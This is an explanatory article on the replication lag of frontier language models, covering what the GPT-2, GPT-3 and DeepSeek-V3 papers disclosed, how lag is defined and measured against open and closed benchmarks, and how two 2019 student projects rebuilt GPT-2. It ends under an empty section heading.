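# How long outside groups took to replicate published frontier language models, 2019 to 2025

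## What a published language model contains and what its paper leaves out

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. Chatbots and many translation and programming tools run on such models. A few companies train the largest ones. Since 2019, several of these companies have published papers about new models but withheld some of what others would need to reproduce them: the finished model, the software that trained it, or the text it learned from. Other groups, including university laboratories, volunteer collectives and rival companies, have then tried to build the same models.

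The core of every language model is a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. GPT-2, which the American company OpenAI announced in February 2019, has about 1.5 billion of them. Its successor GPT-3, from May 2020, has 175 billion. Training sets these numbers. In the long first stage, called pretraining, the software goes through an enormous body of text divided into tokens (words or pieces of words). It computes a probability for each possible next token, then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Anyone with the finished weights can run the model without repeating this training, but a group without them has to do the training itself.

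The standard score for a language model follows from the same idea. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, write the probability of a text as a product: the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Perplexity takes the average negative logarithm of those probabilities and exponentiates it:

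perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) )

Published scores give an outside group a target even when it has nothing else to work from. One such score is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that spread its probability evenly over 20 candidates at every step, with the right one always among them, would score 20. On the Penn Treebank, an old test collection of English text, the smallest version of GPT-2 scored 65.85 and the largest 35.76. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported a score of 20.5 for GPT-3.

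### The parts of a training recipe

The first part of a published model is its architecture, the plan of the network, which includes the number of layers and their width. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are both Transformers, a design researchers published in 2017. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, each of which outputs 1,600 numbers per token; GPT-3 has 96 layers, each of which outputs 12,288. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parts at a time. It has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. A paper can convey an architecture well in a page or two of dimensions and equations.

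Training text is harder to pass on. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues collected every web page linked from a Reddit post with at least three "karma", the site's measure of readers' approval. This gave them 45 million links and, after cleaning, about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes. For GPT-3, OpenAI started from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes using a classifier, a small program that scored each page on its resemblance to text of known quality. OpenAI then selected pages at random, with higher-scoring pages more likely to be kept, so that a few low-scoring ones remained. The paper gives the formula for this selection, but OpenAI had trained the classifier partly on its own GPT-2 text and a private collection of books, so an outsider who followed the description exactly would still end up with a different filter.

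Before training, a tokenizer has to split the text into tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer starts from the 256 possible values of a byte and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together, until it has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Radford and colleagues noticed that this method wasted space on separate entries for "dog", "dog!" and "dog?", so they barred most merges between letters and punctuation.

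Hyperparameters are the settings that people choose before training starts. They include the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size, which is the amount of text used in each update. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.00006 over the first 375 million tokens, then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of that peak. The peak was a tenth of the rate they used for their smallest model. They increased the batch size from 32,000 tokens to 3.2 million.

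A model of this size also needs software that spreads the work over many chips. At two bytes each, 175 billion weights fill 350 gigabytes, several times the memory of any graphics chip on sale in 2020. OpenAI therefore split GPT-3 by dividing individual matrix multiplications between chips and placing different layers on different chips. It used Nvidia V100s in a cluster that Microsoft provided. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's later H800s and a training framework it wrote in-house.

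The usual measure of how much work the chips do is training compute, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Brown and colleagues estimate it with a rule of thumb. Each token costs one multiplication and one addition per weight on the way forward through the network, and working out the corrections on the way back costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations per weight per token. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so:

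6 × 174.6 billion weights × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

The same rule, applied to DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens, gives about ten times as much.

Even with all of that, a training run can fail. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, says research reports show only what worked. They leave out the loss spikes (sudden jumps in the model's error), the night-time repairs to the program that feeds in the data, and a subtle bug in the code that divided matrix multiplications between chips. Lewis Tunstall, who also works at Hugging Face, says in the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. The guide and the lecture share much of their wording, so they count as one source, but it comes from people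 who train models for a living, and the GPT-3 paper supports some of it. Its list of contributions credits Scott Gray with fast low-level code for the chips, Prafulla Dhariwal with memory savings that let the whole run use half-precision numbers, and Aditya Ramesh with experiments on "loss scaling", a trick that keeps very small numbers from vanishing at that precision. The appendix on training settings covers none of this work.

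Philosophers and sociologists call such know-how tacit knowledge, meaning what practitioners can do but have not, or cannot fully, put in writing. A bread recipe may tell the cook to knead until the dough is ready. An experienced baker knows by touch when that is, but a beginner has to spoil a few loaves first. Some tacit knowledge in machine learning is of this kind, such as a feel for whether a jump in the error will pass or ruin the run. Much of it is more ordinary, such as bugs and failed settings that somebody could have written up but didn't. The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar among physicists in the 1970s, when no laboratory he studied got a new type of laser to work from published articles alone.

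### What OpenAI and DeepSeek disclosed

The table shows what the two companies made public when they announced each model.

| Model | Paper | Code | Data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | Architecture, tokenizer, method of collecting text; no value for the learning rate | For generating text only | Withheld | Smallest of four versions only |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Architecture, hyperparameters, data mixture, type of chip | No training code | Withheld; sources and proportions listed | Withheld |
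| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Architecture, hyperparameters, number and type of chips | Training framework kept in-house | Withheld; total size and a short description | Public |

The GPT-2 paper leaves out details needed to replicate the model. Radford and colleagues write that they tuned the learning rate by hand for each model to get the best perplexity on a held-out 5% of their text, but they don't give the values, so anyone rebuilding the model has to repeat that search. They also don't give the length of training, and write only that the models were still improving with more time. The paper lists the four versions at 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million weights, but OpenAI's November 2019 report gives the first three as 124, 355 and 774 million.

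The GPT-3 paper gives much more detail about settings but is vaguer in places about the training text. It describes two of the five sources, Books1 and Books2, as "internet-based books corpora" and says little more about their contents, though together they supplied about 16% of what the model saw in training. Brown and colleagues also meant to remove passages that overlapped with the tests they would later use, but a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. They found the bug too late, and retraining would have cost too much. The paper discloses the bug, but anyone following the described procedure would get slightly different text from what GPT-3 was trained on.

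DeepSeek-AI released the weights of DeepSeek-V3 for anyone to download, and its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives complete settings but describes the training text in only a few sentences. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the report's 14.8 trillion "high-quality and diverse" tokens were "not otherwise documented". The report's well-known figure for the cost of training also leaves out the experiments a laboratory runs before the final training run to find out which settings work.

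Between 2019 and 2024, across these three models, the settings became easier to find and the descriptions of the training data became less detailed. Two companies can't represent a whole industry, but the change matters to anyone trying to rebuild the models. A group could have copied DeepSeek's settings in an afternoon, but it would have had to assemble trillions of tokens of text with very little guidance.

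### Replication, emulation and open release

A replication is a model trained with the stated aim of matching a particular earlier one. An emulation has a similar design and abilities, but its makers were not trying to copy a particular model. Ben Cottier used these terms in *The replication and emulation of GPT-3*, a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The two differ in intent, which can be hard to establish afterwards, since a company that set out to beat GPT-3 will have read the same paper as a group that set out to copy it.

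Open release is a different route, because outsiders don't have to rebuild the parts that the original developer releases, though how much is released varies. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, access on the developer's own website, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Anyone can get the weights of a downloadable, or open-weight, model, even if the developer withholds everything else. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. DeepSeek-V3 is open-weight, so outsiders with enough hardware could run it on the day of its release but could not have trained it from what was released.

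Solaiman points out that nobody can reproduce the same model without all of its original training data. In a strict sense, that rules out replicating any of the three models in the table. Training normally starts from random numbers, so even OpenAI would get different weights if it ran its own recipe again from a different random start.

Two models can still perform alike if their weights differ. When Brown and colleagues trained models of many sizes, the error on unseen text fell along a smooth curve as training compute rose, with only slight departures. They also cite earlier work suggesting that the exact shape of the network matters little within a fairly broad range. If both findings hold, another team that uses about as much compute on text of about the same quality should reach about the same error, even with different weights and a different collection of web pages. This makes replication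 possible, but it depends on matching the quality of the text, which the papers describe least well. Two models with equal average error can also differ on particular tasks, so it takes more than one number to describe the fidelity of a replication (how closely it matches the original in design, data and measured performance).

Outsiders can also learn from a model they can only query. According to Solaiman, test software from the volunteer collective EleutherAI let outsiders work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models OpenAI offered through its programming interface. A more direct method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek used distillation from its own R1 series of reasoning models to improve V3.

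### Why the delay matters

A laboratory that withholds a model only delays others from having it. Unless somebody leaks or steals the model first, the delay lasts as long as outsiders need to rebuild it. This replication lag runs from the model's publication to the point at which an outside group has a model that meets some stated standard of match. Withholding matters much more, for good or ill, if the lag is three years than if it is three months.

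OpenAI considered replication from the start when deciding how to release GPT-2. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced the model, it said it was withholding the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but expected its decision to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give everyone else more time to discuss the consequences. When it released a larger version three months later, it listed the "likelihood and timing of future replication" among its considerations and judged that many others could already train a comparable model.

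The case for delaying a release depends on what people do with the time. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) defend OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 over nine months as giving researchers time to study the risks of each size before the next was released, and the public time to grow warier of what it reads. They found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 in online forums, but no direct misuse in the public places they monitored. The delay may have helped, or the danger may have been small to begin with, and they note that they could not see what state-backed groups were doing. They also concede that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described the model and released a small version, because motivated groups could replicate the model anyway.

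Four years later Irene Solaiman, that report's lead author, had moved to Hugging Face and wrote more about the drawbacks of withholding models. Few organisations have the data and computing power to build large models. When they keep them closed, outsiders cannot properly audit them, and researchers can learn only so much from a website where they type questions and read answers. A group that wants to know where a model's biases come from needs the training data, or at least the weights. It has to wait out the replication lag, and for some groups the wait may never end because they cannot afford a replication. Solaiman also acknowledges that once people can download a model, its makers can hardly track misuse, and users can remove the safeguards.

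Much of this disagreement is about who is affected by the delay. The 2019 report sorts possible misusers into three groups: people with little skill or money, competent programmers who might build a tool for spam, and well-funded teams such as those working for governments. Rebuilding a large model takes skill and money, so withholding the weights hinders the first group most and the third least. It also stops a university department that has no computing budget and no wish to misuse the model. The date of the first replication by a well-equipped outside group is therefore a poor guide to how long everyone else had to wait for access.

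## How to define and measure replication lag

Measured replication lag depends on the start date and end date chosen, and on how closely the new model must match the original. For GPT-3, defensible choices give lags from 7 months to more than 29 months.

Replication lag can be counted from when a laboratory finishes training a model, announces it, or publishes a paper. Counting from the end of training measures the laboratory's whole lead, while counting from publication measures how long outsiders took once they had something to work from. These dates can be months apart. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the summary of a longer study, Ben Cottier estimates that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have. DeepMind held back the paper on its Gopher model for about nine months. Cottier thinks both companies delayed partly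 to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Adding OpenAI's four months increases a lag of 23 months to 27.

Replication lag can be measured up to the date another group finishes training, the date it publishes, or the date anyone can download the result. Even a single open release can have two dates, because the weights may come out after the model does. The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to make the weights public only by 27 July, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government bodies that test AI models. In August, Z.ai, another Chinese company, announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The choice of date matters more when lags are short, since two weeks is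 about a sixth of a three-month lag but a negligible part of a two-year one.

Cottier counts a model as a replication only if somebody trains it from random starting weights, its architecture is identical to the original's, and its scores on the same benchmarks (standard tests) differ from the original's by no more than 2%. The first condition excludes finished models that a group downloads and adjusts. The last excludes even models that score much better than the original.

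Cottier calls the 2% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly with OPT-175B in mind. Researchers at Meta had described that model as comparable to GPT-3, and it was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 benchmarks. With a 1% threshold, the study would have included no successful replication of GPT-3. Averaging also makes the test easier to pass, because a model can fall well short on some tasks and make up for it on others.

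### One model, several lags

Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3, using public documents and interviews or emails with about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. To count as "GPT-3-like", a model had to predict text one token at a time, use all its weights for every token, and have taken at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. The table shows when the main events happened relative to the publication of the GPT-3 paper in late May 2020.

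| Months after the GPT-3 paper | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | December 2020 | DeepMind has trained Gopher, a better model, but does not announce it |
| 12 | May 2021 | Other GPT-3-like models begin to appear |
| 18 | December 2021 | DeepMind publishes its paper on Gopher |
| 20 | February 2022 | EleutherAI releases GPT-NeoX-20B, which falls short of GPT-3 |
| 22 | April 2022 | Google publishes a paper on PaLM, a larger and better model |
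| 23 | May 2022 | Meta publishes OPT-175B and gives the weights to researchers who apply |
| 25 | July 2022 | BigScience, an international research collaboration, releases BLOOM, a similar model that anyone can download |
| 29 | November 2022 | Cottier still knows of no model that is both clearly better than GPT-3 and free for anyone to download at once |

The 7-month lag is the relevant measure of how soon a rich competitor could match GPT-3. A university researcher who wanted to examine the weights of such a model had to wait 23 months for one that required an application, or 25 months for one that didn't.

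Gopher's date comes from a single line in the appendix of DeepMind's paper, which gives December 2020 as the "model date". Anyone counting public models in the autumn of 2021, before that paper came out, would have missed a better model that was already most of a year old. Other such models may never have been announced, so the date of the first public replication is only an upper limit on the date of the first replication. Cottier's claims about who could build such models cover only publicly known models, and Cottier sets aside leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part.

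Cottier thinks Gopher was a response to GPT-3. In this account, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, and lacked only the knowledge that a model of this size would be so useful, which the GPT-3 paper gave them. If that is right, a group that lacks only the idea needs roughly 7 months to build a similar model. Cottier also guesses that without the GPT-3 paper and the earlier work on scaling behind it, another laboratory would have made the same discovery about six months later, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. If so, some of what looks like copying would have happened anyway.

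The other early models are harder to use as evidence about replication. Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models from May 2021 onwards whose makers do not appear to have been copying GPT-3. For example, the South Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021. Naver had trained it mostly on Korean text, so a comparison on GPT-3's English benchmarks would have meant little. Models like these show which organisations could have replicated GPT-3, but not how long a replication would have taken.

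Cottier knew of only two groups that openly set out to replicate GPT-3. Meta succeeded by the 2% standard, but EleutherAI fell short, stopping at 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Averaging only successful replications would leave out EleutherAI and make the lag look shorter than it was for the groups that tried.

Most models have no replication lag to measure because nobody tried to copy them. No group has announced a full-size copy of PaLM or Gopher, but this is weak evidence that either would be hard to copy. By the spring of 2022 DeepMind had shown that a smaller network trained on more text could beat Gopher, so a faithful copy would have wasted computing power. Under Cottier's definition, a better model that a group built more cheaply using this finding would not count as a replication.

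Cottier acknowledges that many of the study's estimates have ranges spanning a factor of ten, that all its cases come from one narrow field, and that it takes little account of anything after September 2022. The publication dates are reliable, though, and most of the spread in the table comes from them.

### Lag by score

Since exact copies are so rare, most later estimates drop the requirement of a similar design and compare test scores. They ask how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, meaning models that people can use only through the developer's own website or programming interface. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the calculation as a simple subtraction. For an open-weight model released on date *t* with score *s*:

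lag = *t* − (earliest date on which any closed model had scored *s* or more)

An estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones will be longer if it averages over every day than if it uses only release days, because the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later Moonshot model, scored 337 on this index. Its weights became public on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, became the first closed model to reach that level. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

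The research organisation Epoch AI has published the most widely used averages. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126 on this scale, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores about 150.

The measured lag for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, depends on which model it is compared with. It came out 16 months after GPT-4, the model that open developers had been chasing. Epoch AI credits an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek-V2, with matching GPT-4 after about 14 months. By the time Llama came out, GPT-4 was no longer the best closed model. Raschka puts Llama only 71 days behind, which matches the time since OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. By Epoch's rating Llama was not behind at all, because it was level with the leading closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which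 was one month old.

Llama scored 128 on Epoch's index and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, but Epoch treats two models as level when the difference between their scores is not statistically significant. Using this rule, it found in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months), which it rounded to three in its headline.

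In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the average lag for the year so far at four months, using a different method from the one it had used in October. In October, it had measured the time between the open and closed curves at each score. For the new figure, it took the best open-weight model available on each day of the year and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. The open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is lenient, and when Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The increase from three months in the October report to four in the May report is smaller than that two-month difference, and four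 lies inside the earlier confidence interval, so the increase is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

Epoch AI also reports the gap in points, which allows a rough cross-check. The gap was 8 points in May. Epoch found in a separate analysis that the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes about seven months. The conversion is crude because the top score rises in jumps as new models come out, but the result is closer to the strict figure than to the headline one.

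Epoch AI has not published a newer average for general ability, but it has tested particular skills. Its running list of results, *Open-weight models*, includes a September 2026 test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, in which open models trailed by about seven months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months, using data on the length of task a model can complete. That length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5).

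### Public and private tests

All these figures depend on the tests, and developers can train for a test. If a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in the training text by accident, or a developer can keep adjusting a model until its score on them improves.

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 LessWrong analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, looked for this effect on 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. It set a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when a closed model first passed each threshold to when an open model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. About 110 such crossings met the analysis's standards. Open models were four to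 six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

Some of the difference probably has causes other than overfitting, which is training that raises test scores more than it raises ability. All three benchmarks that the analysis classed as "reasoning" are private, so open models may be weaker at reasoning. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. Closed models may also have had an advantage, since OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that counts as private here, and has access to most of the problems. Few benchmarks have been run on every important model, so the analysis also relied on judgements about which crossings to trust. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made those judgements, and the human researchers overruled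 it in some cases.

CAISI, a US government testing body, found a similar pattern in a single model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared it with several American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of bugs from real software projects, GLM-5.2 scored 75 and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, the scores were 42 and 78. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai had named. PortBench requires writing a whole program in a new programming language, which is a bigger job than fixing one bug, so a wider gap would be natural even without overfitting. But the gap was six times as wide, which still suggests that the public score overstated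 GLM-5.2's ability.

GLM-5.2 also shows how much one model's lag can vary between tests. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. On CAISI's combined measure, it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it four months behind on 70 short cybersecurity exercises. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got no further than a model nearly seven months older. The institute gives the long simulation less weight because it has only a few of them. The institute also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill or because it loses track during a long task.

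Trends in the lag are even less certain. AISI found that the cybersecurity gap, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed to 4 to 7 months. The LessWrong analysis found that the general gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, and had grown since. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a straight line through the lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to predict, half-jokingly, that they would reach zero on 3 December 2026. The average lag over 18 separate benchmarks, however, had stayed flat at just under five months. On the predicted date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

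No single set of tests suits models from every year. The Artificial Analysis index consists of problems that are hard for today's models, so models from 2023 all score near the bottom and their order there is partly noise. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* repeated the calculation with Epoch's index instead and got a clearly different curve. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that measuring all past models with a single set of benchmarks is a mistake, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Comparing a lag from 2023 with one from 2026 is therefore risky, even on the same index.

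### Catching up without replicating

Secrecy distorts the two kinds of lag in opposite directions. When a replication is kept secret, as Gopher was for its first year, outsiders look slower than they were. Open models look closer to the frontier than they are when a closed model is hidden, because nobody can include it in the comparison. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, so it expects its figures to understate the true gap. A delay between announcement and release has a similar effect. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so any measured lag behind o3 differs by almost four months depending on which date is used.

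An open-weight lag also depends on whether companies choose to release their models' weights. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark but, unlike with Llama, kept the weights private. It scored 155 on Epoch's index, about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months before. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released later the same month, scored 152. Muse Spark did not shorten the open-weight lag because nobody outside Meta could download it.

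A model can match an earlier model's score even if its developers never worked out how the earlier one was made. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4's score on Epoch AI's index in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4 came out. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a sixth as much training compute as OpenAI had. DeepSeek caught up by building a different model, so the 21-month gap is weak evidence of how long a group trying to copy GPT-4 would have needed.

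## Replicating GPT-2 from its paper

GPT-2 is better evidence about replication than GPT-4, because two student projects tried to rebuild it in 2019 from OpenAI's description. Connor Leahy, working alone in Munich, had hardware at least as powerful as OpenAI's, but his model predicted text worse than the smallest GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, adapted another group's training code and reported scores close to those of the full-size GPT-2. Both projects finished before OpenAI released the full model.

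### The staged release

OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper and the smallest of the model's four versions in February 2019. In May it released the version with 355 million weights, along with texts generated by all four sizes so that researchers could practise detecting machine-written text. It released the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

OpenAI used the time between releases to have outside partners test the models. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. It also acknowledged that other developers had released larger models since August, but it had kept to its schedule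 to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

OpenAI made these decisions knowing little about other groups' work. Before the announcement, it was unsure whether other laboratories would build similar models, or how soon. Solaiman and colleagues write that OpenAI was later "largely unable" to learn how far replication efforts had progressed.

### Leahy's attempt

Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich when he announced in June 2019 that he had trained a copy of the largest GPT-2. He had no research funding, but a Google programme for researchers gave him free use of TPUs, the company's AI chips. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) he estimates that he worked on the project for about 200 hours and spent €600 to €800 on other cloud services. He had never used a TPU or a Transformer before. The final run took about a week, with interruptions, on a block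 of linked TPUs that he describes as more powerful than OpenAI's machine.

Leahy spent some of the 200 hours on problems unrelated to language models. Google's documentation described a way to link several TPUs by passing a list of their names to a function, but Leahy's program kept crashing when he tried it. After hours of looking for a mistake in his own code, he read the function's source code and found that nobody had written that feature yet.

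He also had to settle several matters that OpenAI had left out of the paper:

- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's signals at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Leahy did not know how OpenAI had used it. OpenAI's public code was no help, because it only runs finished models and has no dropout setting, as the Hugging Face user simeneide found in *Dropout?*
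- He was also unsure of the learning-rate schedule, meaning how OpenAI had changed the learning rate during the run.
- The optimizer is the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights. Leahy believed OpenAI had used one called Adam, which keeps two extra numbers for every weight, or about 12 gigabytes for this model at four bytes each. He could not fit that into a TPU's memory and used a thriftier optimizer, Adafactor.
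- He guessed that OpenAI had strung its documents together with a marker between them. He then added an idea of his own, which was to draw only on texts of at least 512 tokens 70% of the time.
- For data cleaning, he extracted the text of web pages with one program where OpenAI had used two, and threw out anything shorter than about 20 tokens. His links from Reddit were also newer than OpenAI's.

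Leahy at first believed that the model was about as good as GPT-2. His own tests were faulty, since he had let training text mix with test text and had used measures whose mathematics he did not understand. OpenAI then helped him evaluate the model properly, and he published the corrected perplexities:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
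| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly news) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

GPT-2's Penn Treebank score here is slightly worse than the 35.76 in OpenAI's paper, probably because of a small difference in method, but Leahy's model scored so much worse that this doesn't affect the comparison. Even the smallest GPT-2 scored 65.85 on the same test, and Leahy's model had three times that perplexity with about twelve times as many weights.

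Leahy had planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. After talking to other researchers, he kept it private. He thought he had found the faults in his set-up and that they would be easy to fix, but he held off on fixing them. He later co-founded EleutherAI, the collective that attempted to replicate GPT-3.

### OpenGPT-2

Gokaslan and Cohen released their model in August 2019, six months after OpenAI's announcement. They were master's students with no experience of language modelling. They started from the code for Grover, a GPT-2-style model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to generate and detect fake news. They changed Grover's training objective to match GPT-2's and left its hyperparameters largely unchanged (Gokaslan, Cohen et al., *OpenGPT-2*, 2019). The training would have cost about $50,000 at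 cloud prices, but Google donated the computing power through the same programme that had supplied Leahy.

The group replicating GPT-2 had to build its own training text. They took links from an archive of Reddit posts, keeping those with more than three upvotes, and dropped links to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text. They also removed Wikipedia, because several of the standard tests draw on it. One program extracted the text from each web page, and another discarded text that was not in English. To remove near-duplicates, they broke each document into overlapping runs of five words or tokens and deleted documents whose sets of runs were more than 50% similar to another document's. They also dropped documents under 128 tokens, since short documents tended to be less coherent. They published the result as OpenWebText, so the next group would not have to repeat this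 work.

The group that built OpenWebText could not tell whether its filters matched OpenAI's. It tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with questions about the model and its evaluation, without success. OpenAI had by then published a sample of 260,000 documents from its own training text, but the group had built OpenWebText before the sample came out. Documents in the sample were all between 40 and 1,024 tokens long, while OpenWebText had no upper limit and excluded many documents at the short end of that range.

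Gokaslan and colleagues nevertheless report "similar perplexities over most datasets". This standard is looser than the 2% margin Ben Cottier later used for GPT-3, and "most" implies some exceptions, but the result is still very different from Leahy's. Their work also let anyone download a model of this size more than two months before OpenAI released its own.

### Code and luck

Both projects used donated TPUs, collected pages linked from Reddit and extracted the text with the same software, and neither knew exactly how OpenAI had filtered its data. Differences in the training text are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between them. Leahy blamed his hyperparameters and training set-up. Gokaslan and Cohen hardly had to choose any hyperparameters, because Grover's developers had already found settings that worked on a similar model and put them in the code.

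Experiments by the programmer Giles Thomas give some idea of how much such settings matter. Thomas trained small GPT-2-style models, changing one setting at a time, and measured their loss. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a fall of 0.1 means perplexity about 10% lower. Two of the settings Leahy had been unsure about made the most difference. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32h* (2026) reports that a better learning-rate schedule lowered the loss by 0.09 and removing dropout lowered it by 0.05. On the same scale, Leahy's model was 0.85 worse than GPT-2 on WikiText2 and 1.7 worse on Penn Treebank. The comparison is rough, because Thomas used a much smaller model and started from settings that already worked. But it suggests that slightly wrong settings don't explain Leahy's results and that his model had a more serious problem, such as a bug or a value far outside the workable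 range.

If so, a reliable test may have been the most useful thing Leahy lacked. With correct perplexities a day or two into the run, he could have seen that something was wrong, stopped and looked for the cause. Working code makes such faults less likely, but so does having more people check the work, and the Brown project had two students and two professors among its authors. It also finished two months later than Leahy's. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much of the result was due to Grover's code. They also don't show how often such attempts fail, since a group whose copy came out badly had little reason to announce it.

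### How many others succeeded

In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with "more than five groups" that had replicated GPT-2. It did not name them or explain what it counted as a replication. It added that these conversations were difficult because they involved talking frankly about private systems. If any of those groups had matched the full model, it did so within six months of GPT-2's publication.

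The public record fits that estimate, though it contains few strict copies. By August Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 with 8.3 billion weights, more than five times the size of OpenAI's largest version. The writer Gwern's *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* lists OpenGPT-2, Grover, Nvidia's model, Google's T5, Microsoft's DialoGPT and others as replications or extensions. Several of these differ from GPT-2 in design or purpose, so they are evidence only that their makers could have copied it.

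OpenGPT-2 alone supports OpenAI's concession that "security through obscurity" could no longer protect GPT-2. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, reconsidered the original decision in an essay five years later. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark compared forecasting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

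### Cheaper retraining

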